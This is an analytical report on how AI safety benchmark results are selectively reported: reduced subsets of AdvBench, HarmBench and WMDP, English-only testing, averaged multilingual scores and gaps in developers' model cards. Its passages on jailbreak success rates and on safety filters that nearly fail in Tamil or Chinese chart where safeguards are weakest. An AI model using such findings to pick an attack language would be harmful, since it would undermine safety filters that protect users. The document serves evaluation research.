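These correlations measure only the order of the models, and a subset can preserve the order while getting the scores badly wrong. Suppose three models refuse 95%, 85% and 75% of the harmful requests in a full benchmark, and 80%, 50% and 20% of those in a subset. The subset ranks the models perfectly, but the safest model answers one in five of its harmful requests, compared with one in twenty on the full benchmark.

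Ndzomga measured this difference by using the reduced sets of tasks to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark. R² measures how accurate those predictions are, with 1 being perfect and 0 being no better than guessing the average every time. With the best selection method for each benchmark, and one agent held out at a time, the rank correlation was 0.95 and R² was 0.90. When the held-out agents ran on unfamiliar software for handling tools and memory, the rank correlation fell only to 0.92, but R² fell to 0.65. On one benchmark, R² dropped below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga therefore advises testers to publish rankings rather than raw scores from a reduced benchmark, and to run the full benchmark for claims about absolute ability.

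Many safety claims are absolute in this way. If a developer says that a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, the claim is about the rate itself, and a subset that only preserves rankings can't support it. Applied to a safety benchmark, the 30–70% rule would also remove the requests an attacker would most like to find, the ones that nearly every model answers, because they do little to separate one model from another.

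## What audits show about categories and splits in safety papers

Experiments with full sets of results show how an author could report selectively, but only audits of published papers can show how often this happens. Those audits have mostly measured disclosure, and none seems to have measured selective reporting itself.

### The audit that named silent subsetting

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully they disclosed five things a reader needs to repeat a test: the benchmark's identity (version, subset and grader), the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each item scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly disclosed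 and 1 if fully disclosed.

The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the agents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think the agent papers scored lower partly because of the software field, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks. But in their table, the agent papers averaged 0.44 on software, so dropping that field would lower their overall mean from 0.38 to 0.36.

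The audit was a pilot in which one auditor scored each paper once. In its text, all eight agent papers score 0.5 for benchmark identity, but in its table one of them, AgentBench, has full marks.

The audit's bigger limitation here is that it never counts silent subsetting. A paper gets full credit for the subset if it states the number of items, even if it doesn't explain how they were chosen. Papers that introduce a benchmark are also unlikely to subset silently, since their authors usually want to present the whole benchmark. All twelve benchmarks test abilities such as coding, web browsing and mathematics, so the scores aren't evidence of how safety researchers behave.

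Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that cost is the usual motive, but they didn't ask any authors. They found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites safety evaluations that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 items from larger sets, and reports that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. The usual reasons for using a subset are limited computing power, a wish for harder examples, and poor-quality prompts. Limited computing power is a better reason than it might seem for a list of single questions, because one standard automated attack takes 256,000 passes through the model for each request. But small subsets save less computation than they seem to, because later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on the new subset before they can compare methods on it.

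Small subsets are also noisy. Beyer and colleagues use a formula that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64% for 25 successes out of 50. They argue from examples and don't count how many safety papers use a subset, so the best available evidence comes from checking how papers use particular benchmarks.

### AdvBench: 50 requests out of 520

AdvBench is a set of harmful requests from 2023. A review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), describes it as 520 short requests about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, compiled by hand and not sorted into formal categories. About a quarter of them ask for working code. *SEMA* (2026) notes that the original paper gives 500 requests, but the released file contains 520.

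Many papers use only 50 of the benchmark's 520 requests. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) credits its selection to a 2023 paper led by Patrick Chao. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) gives three reasons for using a 50-item set: earlier papers had used it, regenerating an older method's results on the full set would take too many resources, and the full set contains many duplicates. In late 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* still called the 50 a "standard" subset and used it for its main comparisons. Some papers run the full set. *SEMA* scores all 520 requests, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) also describes the benchmark as 520 requests.

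Researchers who reuse these 50 requests can't have picked them to suit a new method, so the convention is safer in that respect than a new selection of 50, even a well-documented one. Removing duplicates is a weaker argument for the subset, because it justifies a shorter list but probably not one a tenth as long.

The missing results can't be recovered from the papers. An outsider with the list of 50 requests can identify the other 470 and run them, but the published score gives almost no information about their results. A refusal rate of 90% on 50 of 520 requests is compatible with anything from 8.7% to 99.0% on the full set, by the bound for partial scores.

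*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a later project also led by Chao, provides a rough test of whether AdvBench requests are unusual. It reports results by source for 100 harmful requests: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 new ones. One attack on Vicuna, an open model, got a harmful answer to 83% of the AdvBench requests, 58% of the new ones and 69% of the full set. Against GPT-4, the same attack succeeded on 28% of the AdvBench requests and 34% of the full set. Chao and colleagues describe the rates as fairly consistent across sources. With only 18 AdvBench requests, one request moves the rate by more than five points, so the gap on Vicuna could be partly luck. The 18 are also not the same set as the 50 AdvBench requests that papers usually use.

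### HarmBench: one benchmark, many versions

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to end this kind of fragmentation, after finding at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, most with fewer than 100 distinct requests. Their benchmark has 510 requests: 200 standard ones that stand alone, 100 contextual ones that come with background text, 100 for copyrighted material, and 110 that come with an image. They set aside 100 for validation and 410 for the final test, and forbade developers to tune their methods on the test items. The 400 text items are split into 80 for validation and 320 for testing.

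Three of the papers that use AdvBench also use HarmBench. With *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) and *Membrane* (2026), that makes six recent papers, and no two of them score quite the same items:

| Paper | HarmBench text items scored | How the authors explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| *When Skills Meet Safety* | All 400, and 50 of them for a further test | Random draw with a fixed seed |
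| *Membrane* | 320 | The other 80 are for training |
| *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* | 240, with no copyright items | Even the reference models did badly on copyright |
| *SEMA* | Standard items only | "Consistent with prior work" |
| *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* | 100, spread evenly over the categories | The full set is large |
| *For Research Purpose Only* | 80 | A second benchmark, to check the main results |

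*When Skills Meet Safety* has the best disclosure. Its appendix reports that the random sample of 50 has 22 standard items, 15 contextual and 13 copyright, where a proportional draw would have 25, 12.5 and 12.5. Anyone with the seed can rebuild the list. The paper also runs a less resource-intensive test on all 400 items, which gives readers some idea of how typical the 50 are. The sample is too small for results by category, since "general harm" has only three items.

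Spreading a sample evenly over a benchmark's categories changes what the average means when the categories differ in size. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's text items. If *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* spread its 100 items evenly over the benchmark's seven categories of harm, copyright's share fell to about 14%.

Leaving out the copyright items altogether is defensible, because Mazeika and colleagues score them differently, with a program that checks whether the model has reproduced protected text. Leaving out the contextual items is harder to justify. The benchmark's makers included them because their background text makes the harm more specific and nearly impossible to achieve with a search engine alone. A score on standard items therefore omits the requests that the makers thought most realistic. *SEMA*'s phrase "consistent with prior work" identifies the source of its choice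 but doesn't justify it. Beyer and colleagues count 159 items in the earlier paper that *SEMA* follows, about half of the 320 text items in the test split.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* comes closest of the six to selective subset reporting, because it dropped the copyright category after poor results on it. The paper discloses this and says the probable cause was that its training material had few good copyright examples, so readers can allow for the gap. If the full text test split has 80 copyright items, a harm rate of 10% on the other 240 means a rate between 7.5% and 32.5% on all 320. If the paper had reported only that it used 240 HarmBench items, few readers would have noticed the omission.

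*For Research Purpose Only* uses 80 items, the same number as in the text part of the validation split. If they are the same items, the score is fair as long as nobody tuned the method on them. But the benchmark's makers set those items aside for tuning, so a paper that reports a validation score needs to explain how it used the split.

For most of these papers, an outsider can identify the omitted items from HarmBench's public files, because the authors left out whole categories or published their random seed. An outsider can't reconstruct a sample of 100 items that was picked by hand or drawn without a seed unless the authors release the list.

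### WMDP: two subjects out of three

WMDP is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* used its biology part to test a data filter. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers mostly use them to test unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. A successful method lowers the score towards 25% without damaging the model's general knowledge.

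One version of the original paper lists 4,157 benchmark questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It tests only biology and cybersecurity. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also test only those two subjects. All three papers name the subsets they use, but their descriptions of the benchmark don't explain why they omit chemistry.

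These papers may omit chemistry because unlearning methods need hazardous text to train against, and the papers use collections on biology and cybersecurity. If so, the omission has the same justification as testing a biology filter only on biology. It would still be worth knowing whether the knowledge of chemistry survives unlearning, since WMDP is meant to cover all three kinds of weapon.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) goes further and tests only cybersecurity, where the score falls from 43.1% to 26.5%. It uses a model with published results so that the figures for rival methods can be copied from Li and colleagues, but this does not explain why it leaves out biology.

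Some papers combine the two parts into one number. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a "WMDP-Avg." from biology and cybersecurity, a label that a hurried reader could easily take for the whole benchmark. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) defines its combined score as

√((biology² + cybersecurity²)/2),

which penalises a method for leaving either score high. It can't penalise a method for chemistry. Suppose a method lowers biology and cybersecurity to 30% each and leaves chemistry at 45%. The combined score is 30%, but the same formula with three parts gives 35.7%. Counting every question equally makes less difference and gives 31.7%, because chemistry has only 11% of the questions.

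Researchers can run the chemistry questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a company document, gives chemistry scores for four ordinary models, all about 10 to 17 points below their biology scores. Because unlearning aims for low scores and models start lower on chemistry, it isn't clear that omitting chemistry makes a paper's results look better. If a paper releases its altered model, an outsider could check by running the chemistry questions on it.

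### Why the choice stays open

Authors have this much freedom partly because the benchmarks are poorly standardised. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026, of which 165 cover only English. Some benchmarks use the same metric name for different measurements. For example, the attack success rate counts every successful attack in some benchmarks, while others count only distinct strategies or grade the answers by severity. Solanke gives examples of these differences but no total, so it isn't clear how common they are.

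Authors can also choose among several scores from the same test. One benchmark in the catalogue, NESSiE, checks whether a model withholds information it shouldn't give and provides information it should. It gives separate scores for safety, helpfulness, and managing both at once. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but fail completely on the joint score. Reporting only the safety score therefore leaves out the important result, even when the model was tested on the whole benchmark.

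Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is a pass rate, which counts a mildly harmful answer the same as a very dangerous one.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four categories of request to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, 95.1% about hate, 84.8% for sexual content and 80.6% about violence and extremism. The plain average is 89.6%, and leaving out violence raises it to 92.6%. They then multiply the share of requests that the model answers by how often people make such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. By this formula, sexual content leads to about 9 harmful answers per 1,000 queries and violence to about 1.5.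 The paper's table instead lists 1.2 for sexual content and 11.5 for violence, which doesn't follow from the formula and makes violence look like the bigger problem. With either set of figures, the category that matters most depends on what an author wants to estimate, and authors can defend more than one answer.

Benchmark developers could reduce the confusion by correcting their benchmarks and publishing official short versions, but few seem to keep working on them. Solanke found stale code repositories for 137 of the 195 benchmarks and stale datasets for 96. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Four had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. The developers blamed the cost and the lack of incentives. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. The five were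 recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and can't represent the field, but their answers fit Solanke's counts.

When a benchmark's makers don't fix its flaws, later authors make their own fixes. AdvBench contains duplicates, for example, so every author has a legitimate reason to cut the set, but there is no official reduced list to use. Beyer and colleagues recommend that makers publish small predefined subsets for people who can't run the full benchmark. This would keep runs small while removing most of the choice about which items to include.

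### The audit that is still missing

No published audit appears to compare the scores that safety papers report with the scores they leave out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses a similar method, checking claims in a large body of papers, but it deals with AI capabilities. The cases above show that partial results are common in some areas of safety research and that authors disclose them unevenly, but not whether the reported results look better than the missing ones.

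An audit to estimate how common selective reporting is would begin with a fixed release of each benchmark and a list of its parts. The items need careful counting, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found 571 records in a release of one benchmark whose paper describes 569. The auditors would then draw papers at random from all those that use each benchmark, including papers that ran all of it, because they couldn't make the estimate from suspicious papers alone.

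For each paper, two people would independently record which parts it reports, how many items it used, how the authors chose them, and whether an outsider could rebuild the list. They should not see the scores, which might bias them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that such coding is possible on a large scale. Two language models independently coded 628 papers that use AI systems as judges, and Anand checked their work against blind human coding. Agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Fewer than one in four papers reported whether their authors had run the evaluation more than once.

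The rerun is the expensive part of the audit. The auditors should repeat the reported part before running the omitted part, because a mismatch in the reported part would mean that something has changed, such as the model or the judge. This is a serious risk with models that companies can alter. By June 2024, the success rate of one set of published JailbreakBench prompts against OpenAI's models had fallen to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. The audit would therefore have to rely mostly on models with downloadable weights and papers with released code. Researchers who release their code may be more careful than average, so the audit could understate the problem.

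Failed runs need the same attention as omitted ones, because an auditor who dropped them without saying so would also be reporting a selective subset. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, one model's run stopped after 228 of 571 records, and another model gave valid verdicts on only 20.1%. Repeated runs can also mislead. Anand found that 99.8% of the supposedly repeated judgments were initially copies, because the service had stored its first answers and returned them again.

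A simple comparison of reported and omitted scores isn't enough, because some parts of a benchmark are harder for every model. For a paper that claims an improvement, the auditors should compare the size of the improvement in each part:

G = (m_reported − b_reported) − (m_omitted − b_omitted),

where m is the score with the new method and b is the score of the baseline it is meant to beat. Suppose a method raises the refusal rate from 80% to 90% on the reported items, but only from 76% to 78% on the omitted ones. The gains are 10 points and 2 points, so G is 8 points in the paper's favour.

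A single paper would rarely give a clear answer. If a paper reports 50 items and omits 270, with refusal rates near 90%, the standard error of G is about 6.5 points when all four scores vary independently. Averaging over 100 papers would reduce it to about 0.65 points. The uncertainty would be larger if many of the papers used the same 50 items, because items that happened to favour one paper would favour the others too.

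The auditors would also have to be open about their own choices. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, for example, discloses that its protocol files have no independent timestamps and that the later ones respond to earlier results. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) recommends publishing a log of every error found during an audit, with the date, how it was found, which results it affected, and what readers would have wrongly believed.

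G could be positive on average for an innocent reason, because authors may develop a method on the same part of a benchmark that they later report, and the method may work best there. The auditors could test for this by comparing papers that use an inherited subset, such as the 50 AdvBench requests, with papers whose authors made their own. If G is large only in the second group, selection becomes a more likely explanation. To confirm it, the auditors would need to get those authors' run logs and check them for scores on the unreported parts.

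## Which languages safety results cover

Several research groups have counted the languages that safety work covers, though nobody has counted how often safety papers leave out categories or splits. English dominates every language count. These counts show which results are missing from the literature, but not whether anyone ran the missing tests and withheld the scores.

### Counting the languages

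For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for research on language processing. They read nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety. Their yearly counts add up to 218 papers, of which 169 (78%) studied only English. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language.

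Yong and colleagues conclude that the imbalance has grown, which is true in absolute numbers. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the English-only share fell from 81% in 2020–2022 to 77% in 2023–2024, so the gap widened because the whole field grew.

Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never mention the word "English", while every paper that covers another language, or several, names them. When a paper named no language, the researchers inferred it from the datasets. To check their coding, they had pairs of people read the same papers. Agreement on whether a paper names its language averaged 0.80 after correcting for chance.

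Failing to name the language is poor disclosure, but it is silent subsetting only if the benchmark has other languages to leave out. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 benchmarks, or 85% of the total, are English-only, so running one of them in full omits no language subset, however narrow the result. The 85% figure is probably a little rough, since Solanke defines fixed coding terms for fields such as task type but not for language. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review in which 78.5% of safety datasets were English-only.

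In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) read developers' technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026, 15 of them with downloadable weights. Developers reported safety results in more than one language for four models: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the other 19, they either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests, and the audit doesn't separate these two groups.

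That count may be slightly low. Uppadhyay and colleagues did not include multilingual safety in the five yes-or-no items they defined for scoring the releases, so it is unclear what they counted. Llama 3 is in their sample but not among the four, although Yong and colleagues describe its report as giving results in eight languages from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Yong and colleagues also found little multilingual safety reporting in their own smaller count. Of 24 top-ranking chatbots with a published report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

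### What a missing language can hide

XSafety, an early benchmark, shows how much an English score can leave out. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,800 prompts covering 14 safety issues, had them translated so that each was available in ten languages, and tested four models of the time. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. The last row is a recalculation over the seven non-English languages that all four models support.

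| | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| German | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Russian | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Arabic | 9.2 | 17.4 | unsupported | 56.6 |
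| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | unsupported | 81.6 |
| Published non-English average | 15.9 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 |
| Average over the seven shared languages | 13.8 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 23.2 |

All four models were safest in English. An English-only report on ChatGPT would have shown one unsafe answer in 100, when the rate in Bengali was more than one in three. The least safe language was Bengali for ChatGPT and Vicuna, Japanese for PaLM-2 and Hindi for LLaMA-2, so adding a single language to an English test would not have found the least safe language for every model. Wang and colleagues chose ten widely spoken languages in which models could already hold a conversation, which left harder languages untested.

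These models are long out of date. In their joint exercise, government AI safety institutes found smaller gaps in two later models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Vij and colleagues report that every language came within about 10–15% of the English results. The share of acceptable answers stayed above 80% for one model and 60% for the other, but they don't say which was which. The weakness outside English appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little training text, such as Swahili. The smaller gaps can't be read as a trend since XSafety, because the prompts, scoring and models all differ. The institutes also ran the tests only once in each language for their main results.

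Much larger gaps still appear in the filters that companies place around models. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. One of these, RabakBench, tests filters on the languages of Singapore. WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text, scored 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32% on Tamil. These are F1 scores, which are high only when a filter catches most harmful messages and raises few false alarms. At 2.32%, WildGuard either missed nearly all the harmful Tamil messages or raised alarms that were nearly all false. Its makers had evaluated it only in English, so the failure is not surprising, but no English score could have revealed it. AWS Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter, scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese.

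Languages with less training text sometimes get better scores. In a shared task on hate speech that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system for Bodo, a language of north-east India, scored 0.85, against 0.81 for English. The organisers partly credit better data, since the people labelling the Bodo messages agreed with one another far more often than those labelling the English ones. In another benchmark, LinguaSafe, Claude gave harmful answers less often in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more often treated harmless requests as dangerous. Leaving out Arabic would therefore make Claude look worse on the first measure and better on the second.

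Even a separate score for each language can hide a weakness. In one of the reviewed benchmarks, models that seemed safe when testers wrote in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese. In another, mixing languages within a sentence raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% compared with attacks in English alone. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages. A paper that reports results for "Indonesian" may therefore have tested only formal Indonesian.

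### When the average hides the weak language

A developer can test every language and still conceal the weakest by publishing only the mean. In the XSafety results, ChatGPT had a lower average unsafe rate than PaLM-2, 15.9% against 18.7%. Yong and colleagues used the published version of the same results to show that PaLM-2 does better when each model is judged by its worst language, with an unsafe rate of 29.9% against ChatGPT's 37.4%. They describe average scores as the norm in multilingual safety work, although the worst score matters more against attackers who can choose their language.

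Averages can also cover different languages for different models. Wang and colleagues reported average unsafe rates outside English of 23.6% for LLaMA-2 and 33.4% for Vicuna, but LLaMA-2's average leaves out Arabic and Bengali, which it didn't support and which were two of Vicuna's three worst languages. Over the seven languages that both supported, the rates were 23.6% and 23.2%, so LLaMA-2's apparent advantage came entirely from the two omitted languages. Wang and colleagues disclosed the omission with an asterisk and a note, and they had a good reason to skip unsupported languages, so it isn't cherry-picking. Still, a reader who copied only the averages into another paper would have spread a misleading comparison.

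Developers of multilingual safety benchmarks usually publish results for each language. Mustafa and Wu gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it reports results by language. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero, but all seven cover only one language. Of the other 20, 19 got full marks. The scoring was fairly subjective. When the second author rescored a sample of benchmarks on all nine of the review's criteria, the two agreed exactly on only 51% of the scores. Still, the pattern suggests that poor results in a language are more likely to go unreported later, when someone else runs the benchmark and quotes a single score.

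A mean of WildGuard's Singlish and Tamil scores, for instance, would be about 41%. That looks like a mediocre filter, when in fact it worked tolerably in one language and hardly at all in the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of combining them into one score. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

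### Why languages go missing

Authors might leave out a language because they have no test data, distrust the translations or the automatic judge, can't afford the work, or never thought of it. They might also drop a language after seeing a bad score. The evidence can rule out some of these explanations in particular cases, but it can't distinguish between all of them.

A lack of data may explain why safety tests omit a language such as Burmese, but it can't plausibly explain why they omit French when testing for ordinary harms such as toxicity. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found safety datasets in 111 languages. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each.

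Data are much scarcer for tests of weapons and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such tests need people who are fluent in the language and expert in the subject, and that export controls can restrict who may see the questions. These obstacles are real, although the Forum represents the developers whose gaps it is explaining. General multilingual benchmarks also contain little about safety. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 datasets from such benchmarks and found only about 25 dataset-language pairs that tested safety or toxicity.

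Bad translation is a problem, but apparently not the main cause of the gaps in scores. LinguaSafe's makers found errors in 71% of their Bengali translations and cut this to 12% by having language models and people revise them. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), an analysis of 1.9 million responses in ten languages, found only a weak correlation between mistranslation and the safety gap. In XSafety, every model was safer in English than in Chinese, even though 13 of the 14 sets of prompts were originally in Chinese and had to be translated into English. An author may still have left out a language because the translations looked unreliable, whether or not they affected the scores.

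Automatic judges are another weak point. XSafety machine-translated answers into English and used ChatGPT to decide whether they were unsafe. Human checkers found its decisions correct 88.5% of the time, and the 11.5% error rate is larger than the seven-point gap between ChatGPT's own English and Chinese results. In the institutes' exercise, the judge model's scores looked fairly similar across languages until people who knew the languages checked them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) highlights discrepancies in Telugu and Farsi. The Frontier Model Forum instead names Japanese and Telugu as the worst cases, so the problem may also affect languages with plenty of training text. A follow-up exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two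 judge models and kept the human checkers.

But distrust of judges is probably not a common reason for omitting languages, since researchers mostly trust them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges across several languages or in languages with little training text. It found that researchers tend to trust the judges too much and usually rely on just one. Its search also found a paper that rejected such judges as unreliable for these languages, but that paper kept the languages and used a more objective scoring method instead.

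Cost is a strong reason not to build a new benchmark in Telugu, but a weak reason to ignore a translation that already exists. Collecting harmful messages written by native speakers is expensive. AfriHate, a dataset of hate speech in 15 African languages, took the work of more than 20 institutions, and another project paid its translators $19 to $54 an hour. Correcting a machine translation is far cheaper. Wang and colleagues paid $3,000 for two rounds of professional proofreading, or about 12 cents per translated prompt. Once a translation is public, another team pays only to run and score it.

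I think most English-only papers are the result of habit, although none of these audits asked authors about their reasons. Most benchmarks come only in English, so an author who picks a familiar one never has to decide about other languages. Habit would also explain why some papers don't mention English, since people rarely mention a choice they didn't notice making. But an author with something to hide would also have reason to leave it out, so the omission isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

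None of the audits provides evidence that researchers chose which languages to report after seeing the results, because a language that nobody tested leaves the same gap as one that somebody tested and dropped. Researchers also don't always have an incentive to drop languages with poor scores. Those who build a multilingual benchmark usually want to show that languages other than English need attention, so a terrible score in Bengali helps their case, and they have more reason to leave out a language in which the model did well.

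Selective reporting is hard to distinguish from innocent explanations such as cost and habit because they mostly predict the same gaps. Languages such as Bengali and Telugu have fewer datasets, worse translations and less reliable judges, and models often score worst in them. The explanations are easier to tell apart when a model does badly in a language with plenty of resources. PaLM-2's unsafe rate was 29.9% in Japanese and 21.9% in Bengali. Leaving out Japanese lowers its non-English average from 18.7% to 17.3%, while leaving out Bengali lowers it only to 18.3%. An author trying to flatter the model would therefore drop Japanese, whereas one short of data or good translations would probably drop Bengali. One such omission would prove little, but if authors regularly included Japanese when their model did well in it and left it out when the model did badly, cost and habit would be poor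 explanations.

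## What developers include and omit in model reports

A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a new model. Many people rely on it to decide whether to use the model because they can't run the safety tests themselves. The developer decides what to include. Developers reported multilingual safety results for only four of 23 recent releases, and researchers have counted other omissions.

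### How much developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored the documents released with 186 models on seven topics, including bias, privacy and energy use. Each topic scored 0 if the developer reported nothing, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail to put it in context. They scored 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, in the same way. Results published by the model's developer averaged 0.77, while results published by anyone else averaged 2.64.

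The two averages aren't quite comparable. Developers got a zero for every topic they left out. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. A study of bias can't have received zeros for the other six topics, because the average could not then have reached 2.64. The first-party average therefore reflects both how often developers report and how well they do it, while the third-party average mostly measures detail. The first-party average of 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later. The paper's quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for documents released with the models.

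Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The quarterly figures clearly support this for environmental costs, where the average fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in 2025. The decline is less clear for bias, where the average fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 over the same period but was 1.09 in the last quarter studied, the highest since early 2023.

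Unlike the audits of safety papers, this study also asked people for their reasons, in interviews with ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One explained the lack of environmental reporting by saying that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay", given the political climate. These remarks are good evidence that reputation affects which topics developers cover. They don't show that any company withheld a result because it was unfavorable, and they concern whole topics rather than parts of a benchmark.

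Results on standard safety benchmarks were also scarce in 2024. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) checked whether developers or benchmark makers had published results for 24 prominent models on five benchmarks. Of the 120 combinations, 17 had a result and another nine had a result only for an earlier version of the model. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o and all three versions of Llama 3.1, had nothing on any of the five. These counts are now out of date, and a missing result doesn't mean that the developer never ran the test.

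In the most recent count, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Reuters reported the findings on October 9, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes them. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that the firm could match to a specific model, and nine of those had one at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no matching result.

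The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The 3.6% figure also counts every release equally, so a company that published results for its main model but not for eight smaller versions would score one in nine, even if most of its customers used the main model. The summary gives no comparable count for American companies, so the figure can't show how much worse the Chinese record is.

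Ratings of completeness can disagree about the same company. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models against a checklist. xAI scored about 80%, which put it among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the same month, places xAI in a second tier that has "major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure". The checklist also gives credit for technical details such as architecture and token counts, which may explain some of the difference. Deception was poorly documented across the 50 models, which together lost 148 of the 200 points available for that topic.

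Products built on top of models have even less documentation. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers published product-specific system cards for only four of 30 leading AI agents.

### 477 coding tasks out of 500

For several of its models, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The benchmark is relevant to safety because OpenAI also used it to judge how well a model could act on its own. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes completing software tasks autonomously as a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

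OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, a product announcement from April 2025, is unusually open about the tasks it omits. The company explains that 23 tasks could not run on its computers and names each of them. It reports a score of 54.6% on the remaining 477, or 52.1% if the omitted tasks count as failures. If the model had solved all 23, it would have scored 56.7%, so its score on all 500 tasks must lie within a range of 4.6 points.

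OpenAI calls the lower figure conservative, which is right for a customer judging the model's coding ability, but for someone worried about what the model could do on its own, the conservative figure is the highest one, 56.7%. Omitting the tasks is also unlikely to make the model look safer, because it can only raise the score compared with counting them as failures.

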